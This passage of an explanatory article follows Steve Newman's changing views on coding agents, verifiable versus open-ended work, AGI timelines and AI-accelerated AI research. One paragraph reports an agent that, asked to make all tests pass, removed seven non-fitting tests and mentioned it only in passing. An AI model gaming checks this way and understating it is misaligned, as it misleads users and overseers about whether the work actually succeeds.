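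Newman has come to rely on a rubric himself, though for using a model rather than training one. In a spring 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, he described a tool that uses a language model to judge whether each incoming email and chat message is urgent. Urgency has no checkable answer, and the model follows about a page of instructions. But Newman wrote those instructions by adding exceptions one at a time as he noticed the model's mistakes, so the judgement it applies is largely his.

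### Newman's work with agents

Newman's view of coding agents, programs that let a model pursue a goal through many steps, changed within months of the GPT-5 essay. In November 2025, *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described teams that were reportedly getting more done with AI agents every week, with no limit in sight. Early in 2026, he reported his own experience in Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*. He had stopped programming in 2023 but was now building an ambitious set of personal tools without editing the code or even looking at it. Most of the work of connecting one of them to Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and other services took a weekend. He thought agents had crossed a threshold, probably with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

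Agents still needed someone to define success. Newman would ask one to change some code and make sure all the tests passed, then find that it had mentioned in passing that seven tests didn't fit the new code and it would remove them. He found it better to have a second agent check the first one's work and to spell out what he wanted. One prompt took him half an hour to write and saved him at least a day of coding.

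This method makes more work checkable, because a skilled user can often invent a test where none existed. But checking may take much longer than the work itself, as with a thousand-cell spreadsheet that someone built in minutes by repeating formulas. Newman also cited the reporter Jessica Lessin, who had Claude Code make slides about her trip to Davos. The slides were mostly accurate and would have passed a fact-check, but she thought they were useless to anyone who followed technology closely.

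Newman also thought agents were comparatively weak at high-level decisions, but they made execution so easy that he sometimes didn't have to choose between approaches. He once had Claude build six versions of some code rather than work out which approach was best. A commenter on his January 2025 essay had similarly argued that AI workers might not need much taste or context if they were fast and cheap enough. Trying every option works for code, where a failed version is easy to discard, but is less useful to a manager deciding whom to hire.

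Newman had barely changed his view on memory. He expected memory to be "a work in progress for years" and thought it might be as large a project as developing language models.

In the spring interview, Newman considered how agents would have changed the hardest project of his last job, replacing the data engine behind a security company's main product. He would have had them run a hundred investigations into how customers used the old system, since a mistake there could not bring the service down. He would not yet have trusted them to write the new engine, though he wondered whether that might change in a year or two.

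Newman still didn't know how far superhuman skill at gradable work would carry over to marketing, business strategy, managing a team or teaching a class. His instinct was that AI lacked whole categories of ability, and that people overlook this because they don't ask it for things it can't do. But he found it "frustratingly hard" to give good examples, which made him worry that he was wrong. By 2026 he was asking himself the question Simonelli had raised.

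### Later tests of learning and judgement

ARC-AGI no longer supports the argument Newman based on it in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May of that year, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts players in small game-like environments without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. At launch, people could solve all of the environments, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz collected, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra reached 100%.

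So models can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience, at least in this kind of game. That is strong evidence against the idea that examples only remind them of what they already know. It doesn't settle the argument about continuous learning, because a model can master a game within its context window and keep nothing afterwards. Each game also has a clear way to win, so the scores are weak evidence of how models would do at work that lacks one.

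Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their claim is more modest than Newman's original doubt, because they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the gap can grow while AI improves at both kinds of task if it improves faster at one.

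Two 2026 studies of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, give opposite impressions of that gap. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

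*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) instead tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

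The most likely explanation is that models get feedback in TasteVal but not in TASTE. In TasteVal, a model that picks a poor experiment sees the result and can choose a better one next time. In TASTE, it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it, and the only standard is the opinion of experts, who don't always agree. If that is right, how soon a bad guess can be detected matters more than whether there is an answer key. For example, a marketing team learns within weeks whether a campaign sold anything, while a research director may wait years to find out whether a programme was worth funding.

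## What reasoning models did to his estimate of when AGI could arrive

Newman gave his fullest answer on timing in January 2025, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He noted that everyone seemed to know when AGI would come, but their answers conflicted. He described the slowest future he could make a good case for and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face", rather than adding his own forecast. He then listed signs to watch for, based on the differences between the two futures.

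### The slow scenario and the fast one

The slow scenario leaves out wars, other catastrophes and deliberate pauses. In it, larger models bring only modest gains, because good training data is hard to find and the cost is hard to justify. Reasoning models keep scoring higher, but only on encapsulated tasks with checkable answers, and o3's launch results prove to be "a bit of a mirage". Problems that take people more than a few hours remain especially hard. Agents mostly disappoint, and well past 2030 pundits are still saying that this will be the year of agents.

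Getting past these limits takes breakthroughs that come only every few years. AI makes the researchers looking for them about twice as fast, and investors may pull back for a while. By 2035, the last year Newman describes, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. It has disrupted some large companies and job markets but has not drastically changed the world overall.

In the fast scenario, o1 and o3 have shown that developers can train better models on machine-generated data. Computing power can then make up for scarce data and, as AI takes over more of the engineering, for scarce researchers too. Newman expected an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI far surpassed people at self-contained maths and coding problems but was still weak at work such as setting a research agenda. AI companies would try to get past this period by running huge numbers of experiments.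 They would need to get models to learn continuously, keep and revise notes, and handle messy work that depends on its context. Newman admitted that he had no clear idea how they could solve the problem of messy work quickly, and that he assumed they would because the scenario needed it.

The main difference is that in the slow scenario, the technique behind o1 and o3 works well for one kind of problem, while in the fast one it is a general way to turn computing power into ability.

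Even in the fast scenario, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 unless more or less all of three further things happened. Researchers would have to get lucky and make several breakthroughs at least as important as o1's within about two years. Small improvements in training would have to produce large gains in weak areas such as long-range planning. And AI would have to become far more efficient very quickly, because otherwise chip production couldn't grow fast enough to supply most of the economy.

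### Counting breakthroughs

The 2028 date comes from a short calculation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Newman assumed that o3 would follow in January 2025, 22 months later. He counted one major breakthrough in that time, the use of reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If AGI needs *n* more and they keep coming at the same rate, the wait is

T = 22n months

Newman thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs, so he allowed at least twice as long as the step from GPT-4 to o3 had taken. That is 44 months, or until September 2028 counting from January 2025. At the same rate of 22 months each, three breakthroughs would take until July 2030 and four until May 2032. Since "several" usually means more than two, 2028 is the earliest date this method allows, and the method gives no reason to consider it the most likely.

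Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that AGI within three or four years would probably require at least one breakthrough a year. That is almost twice the rate in his calculation, so on this view even the 2028 date depends on research speeding up. He thought bigger budgets and help from AI might speed research up, but harder problems and more complex systems might slow it down.

A single breakthrough is also too little to estimate a rate from. If breakthroughs arrive at random, one in 22 months is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average gap of anywhere from four months to more than 70 years.

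The estimate also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. One commenter listed seven advances of similar size in about ten years, including chain-of-thought prompting and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. That is roughly one every 17 months, and two more at that rate would take until November 2027. But a looser standard may also raise the number of breakthroughs still needed for AGI, so it doesn't necessarily bring the date closer.

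Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued with Newman about timing in 2023, questioned the slow scenario, asking why it would take until after 2035 to overcome the remaining limits if breakthroughs came at least every five years. Newman, posting as snewman, replied that he had meant that scenario to lean pessimistic, and admitted he was "handwaving" about how many breakthroughs AGI needed, how often they came, and calendar dates in general. He mainly wanted people to talk less about benchmark scores and more about which abilities were missing. Kokotajlo agreed with that aim but thought the fast scenario was more likely.

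### Whether AI could make AI research ten times faster

If AI speeds up AI research, the gaps between breakthroughs could shrink. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put a 20% chance on an AI company having automated most of a research engineer's job by January 2027 and made its researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. He thought developers could plausibly reach that point by scaling up existing methods. Full automation would probably need something new, but with research moving so quickly, that might not take long to find.

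Newman answered that a tenfold boost by then would make him think AGI by 2030 more likely, but only because he thought the boost required something close to AGI. He relied on Amdahl's Law, by which a tenfold speed-up on half of a job makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. For a tenfold boost overall, AI would have to do at least 90% of the researchers' work, or 93% if it worked 30 times as fast as people. Newman expected the last tenth to depend heavily on taste and unwritten knowledge. He had never worked in an AI lab, though, and somewhat deferred to people who knew more about them.

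Greenblatt pointed out that the law applies only if someone has to do every part of the job. Suppose a lab divides its effort equally between two lines of research, and AI makes one of them 30 times as fast but is useless for the other. If the lab needs both, its research goes just under twice as fast. If either line can substitute for the other, the lab can put everyone on the faster one and gain much more, until returns diminish. Greenblatt guessed that such shifts would make about a twofold difference in practice, and Newman accepted the point.

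They also disagreed about how much work one person can delegate. Greenblatt compared AI to nearly free junior staff who work ten times as fast, at all hours. Newman replied that when he was a team's only technical lead, the team was probably never more than five times as productive as he was alone. Junior developers sometimes took up more of his time than they saved, because they didn't understand the situation well enough to make good choices. Greenblatt answered that a company could train an AI once and then copy it many times.

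Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, disagreed with them about the bottleneck. He thought AI companies were short of computing power and of the research taste to choose which ideas to try at full scale. A trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a bad choice can waste millions of dollars. If the companies had needed more engineers, he argued, they could have hired them. He expected AI less capable than AGI to at most double the pace of research.

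Greenblatt replied that engineers also make experiments cheaper, and that AI labour was affordable. He estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each running a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to one salary. Another commenter considered staff who spend half their time writing code and half waiting for computing power. If they wrote code ten times as fast, their output would rise by about 80%, which matches Newman's factor of 1.8. Greenblatt agreed, but expected companies to reorganise the work so that people waited less.

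Ruthenis also saw almost no progress in the reliability of AI agents. Kokotajlo disagreed strongly, citing METR, a research group that had spent dozens of staff-years measuring how well models work on their own and had found rapid progress. He argued that steady progress can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person in reliability, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. People who tried each model would still have found it unreliable, even though the next one might be as reliable as the average person. Newman said he leaned towards Ruthenis's view. On coding agents, Kokotajlo turned out to be closer to the truth, since by Newman's later account they crossed a threshold in November 2025.

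The argument about speed resumed in April 2025, when Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves itself extremely fast. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, Newman called it the best-researched case for short timelines but said his own were "substantially longer".

Newman gave the example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of AI research. If AI can't help with ten of them, those ten still account for at least 1% of the work, so research overall can't become more than 100 times as fast. One critic replied that an AI that merely matches people at those activities might still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit to 3,000. Newman answered that speed doesn't help where AI isn't competent, and that even a large number of very fast agents might not be worth much if they choose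 bad experiments.

In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the scenario's authors rejected the bottleneck objection but accepted that forecasts made like project plans are probably too early. Newman admitted in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that he had misunderstood parts of the model. He still found such large speed-ups hard to accept, but said this could be a failure of his intuition.

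### His dates from 2023 to 2026

Newman's statements about timing refer to different achievements, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| When | What AI would have to do | When he thought it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely | Highly unlikely by 2027, but he would not rule out 2030 |
| January 2025 | More than 95% of economic activity, at a competitive cost | Hard to imagine before the end of 2028, and perhaps not by 2035 |
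| August 2025 | AGI, with no new definition | No date |
| Late 2025 | Software projects that take 100 person-years | Early 2030s to late 2030s |
| Spring 2026 | Match the best people at everything | "Quite a ways" off, which might mean only five years |

In 2023, writing as snewman, he argued that four years was too short. In January 2025 he had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years. So o1 and o3 did not bring his earliest date any closer. However, his 2025 definition was more demanding, because it included physical work and jobs that do not yet exist.

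The two models changed his list of conditions. In 2023 it included long-term memory and exploratory work. By 2025 reasoning models had made real progress on exploration, at least in maths and coding. Memory was still on the list, now as continuous learning and access to stored knowledge. He also added planning for problems without clear right answers, and resistance to trickery.

Others reacted more strongly than Newman. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, reasoning models had a big impact inside the AI companies. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was confident that it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. Hassabis's range overlaps with Newman's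 earliest date, but Newman could barely imagine AGI arriving that soon.

GPT-5 had even less effect on Newman. He had drafted his August 2025 essay for Second Thoughts before OpenAI released the model, and he changed none of his points afterward. He added only that GPT-5 could solve PhD-level problems but often misidentified which questions required reasoning.

### Whether longer tasks get easier

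Many forecasts of that period relied on METR's graph of task length. METR times how long people take to do a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By August 2025 that length had reached about two hours and had been doubling roughly every seven months. Some forecasters expected the doubling to speed up, because an AI that can handle a one-month project may already have the skills for a two-month one.

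Newman did not share this intuition. On a two-month project, he might spend the first two weeks building several prototypes or learning a new programming technique, which might not make sense on a one-month project. He didn't expect each doubling to be harder than the last, but saw no clear reason for it to be easier.

In late 2025, he expanded on this in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* by comparing two of his startups. Three people built the first version of Writely in four months, fixing problems as they came up and keeping the whole system in their heads. Scalyr took about 100 person-years. Its engineers had to spot patterns in months of faults and plan changes years ahead, and Newman wrote that his 2005 self could never have done that work.

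He therefore set the bar for fully automated software engineering at projects of 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from a task length of L hours is

D = log₂(200,000 / L)

Starting from two hours, D is about 16.6 doublings, which Newman rounded to 16. At seven months per doubling, his estimate was the beginning of 2035, and he allowed a few more years for AI to become reliable. METR also had early evidence of a four-month doubling time, which would move the estimate to the early 2030s. He warned against taking either estimate too seriously, since both relied on a single graph.

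Task lengths have since grown faster than either rate. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists METR's figures as 40 minutes for o1, about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Task lengths therefore grew 18-fold from o1 to Opus 4.6 in little more than a year, doubling every three to four months. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought that 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable.

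Yet starting from 12 hours moves the date in Newman's calculation only from the spring of 2031 to late 2030, because 14 doublings of four months each would still remain. The target of 100 person-years is so far away that the date depends far more on the doubling time and the choice of target than on the latest score. One reader thought the target was wrong for AI research, where most projects last three or four months, and expected AI to handle medium-sized projects by 2028.

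By November 2025, Newman had heard about teams that used AI to keep improving their own tools, and he called his confidence that full automation was years away "shaken, but not yet broken". As far as he knew, those teams were all working on small, new projects, while most engineers maintain large, old ones.

In spring 2026 he told Cognitive Revolution that it was getting harder to keep the courage of his convictions. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that few outsiders had been able to use, was finding serious security flaws. He said he would give AI 300 points for that, but about 50,000 for matching people at everything. He still thought AI was quite far from doing so, then added that "quite a ways might only be like five years now". That would be 2031, the closest he has come to giving a new date for AGI. But he was describing how short a long wait might have become, and he had stopped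 using his 95% definition.

Other people were also starting to expect AGI soon again. 80,000 Hours asked whether 2026 had brought real evidence or just another cycle of hype, and pointed to the upheaval in programming.

### How his indicators have fared

In a later comment under *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman judged that events were closer to his fast scenario than his slow one, though not to the "full-on" version of it. He thought AI was in the awkward intermediate period he had described. Several of his public indicators support that judgement.

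He wanted to see sustained progress in reasoning, including superhuman scores on very hard tests. In August 2025 he already thought the models' FrontierMath results were arguably superhuman, and the AI proofs of 2026 went further. In his later comment, though, he wrote that the most impressive results always seemed to come with "important asterisks", such as a lack of deep insight. He also wanted the gains to extend to tasks without clear right answers, but the evidence for that is still mixed.

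In the fast scenario, people widely adopted agents in 2026, both at work and at home. Programmers did adopt them. Clark describes an explosion in coding agents, and Newman counted himself among the many people who took up Claude Code in December 2025. But Newman had also asked for agents that could resist scams and trickery, and in the spring he was still unwilling to let one answer his email, partly for security reasons.

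Newman expected spending on data centres to keep growing geometrically if AGI was close. In his August 2025 essay for Second Thoughts, he discussed a widely shared graph comparing AI data centres with earlier building booms. He noticed that railway investment in the 1880s had peaked at three times the AI and telecoms booms combined, while most people were struck by how large the AI boom already was. He also thought nearly all the leading AI companies were short of computing capacity. None of this looks like the pullback in the slow scenario, but a single comparison can't show whether spending has kept growing geometrically since.

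Breakthroughs are harder to judge because AI companies keep many of their methods private. Newman wanted at least one new technique a year on the scale of o1's, preferably one that enabled continuous learning. Outsiders can see that agents suddenly became useful, but not whether a new technique was responsible. Newman had allowed for this, noting that ordinary improvements can also cross a threshold and look like a breakthrough.

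He considered AI's effect on AI research the most important sign, but doubted that outsiders could see it. He later helped write a report on the question, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a July 2025 workshop whose participants included people from the leading AI companies. One successful researcher there said that AI could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company was using it to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself. But the report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

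Anecdotes like these don't show how much faster research as a whole is going, because people pick the tasks that suit the AI. So they neither confirm nor rule out the tenfold boost that Greenblatt gave a 20% chance of happening by January 2027.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When it announced that goal in 2025, Newman wrote that it could not happen without a major breakthrough. At the rates he was using, a two-hour task length would grow to between 35 and 300 hours by March 2028, or one week to two months of work. That might cover a small research project but not the larger ones OpenAI had in mind.

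More data may not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or level off, and that they started from different assumptions about how the research works. Someone who thinks the work is mostly engineering may take the growth in METR's task lengths as a sign of acceleration, but someone who sees computing power and research taste as the bottleneck will want to know whether better models are arriving sooner.
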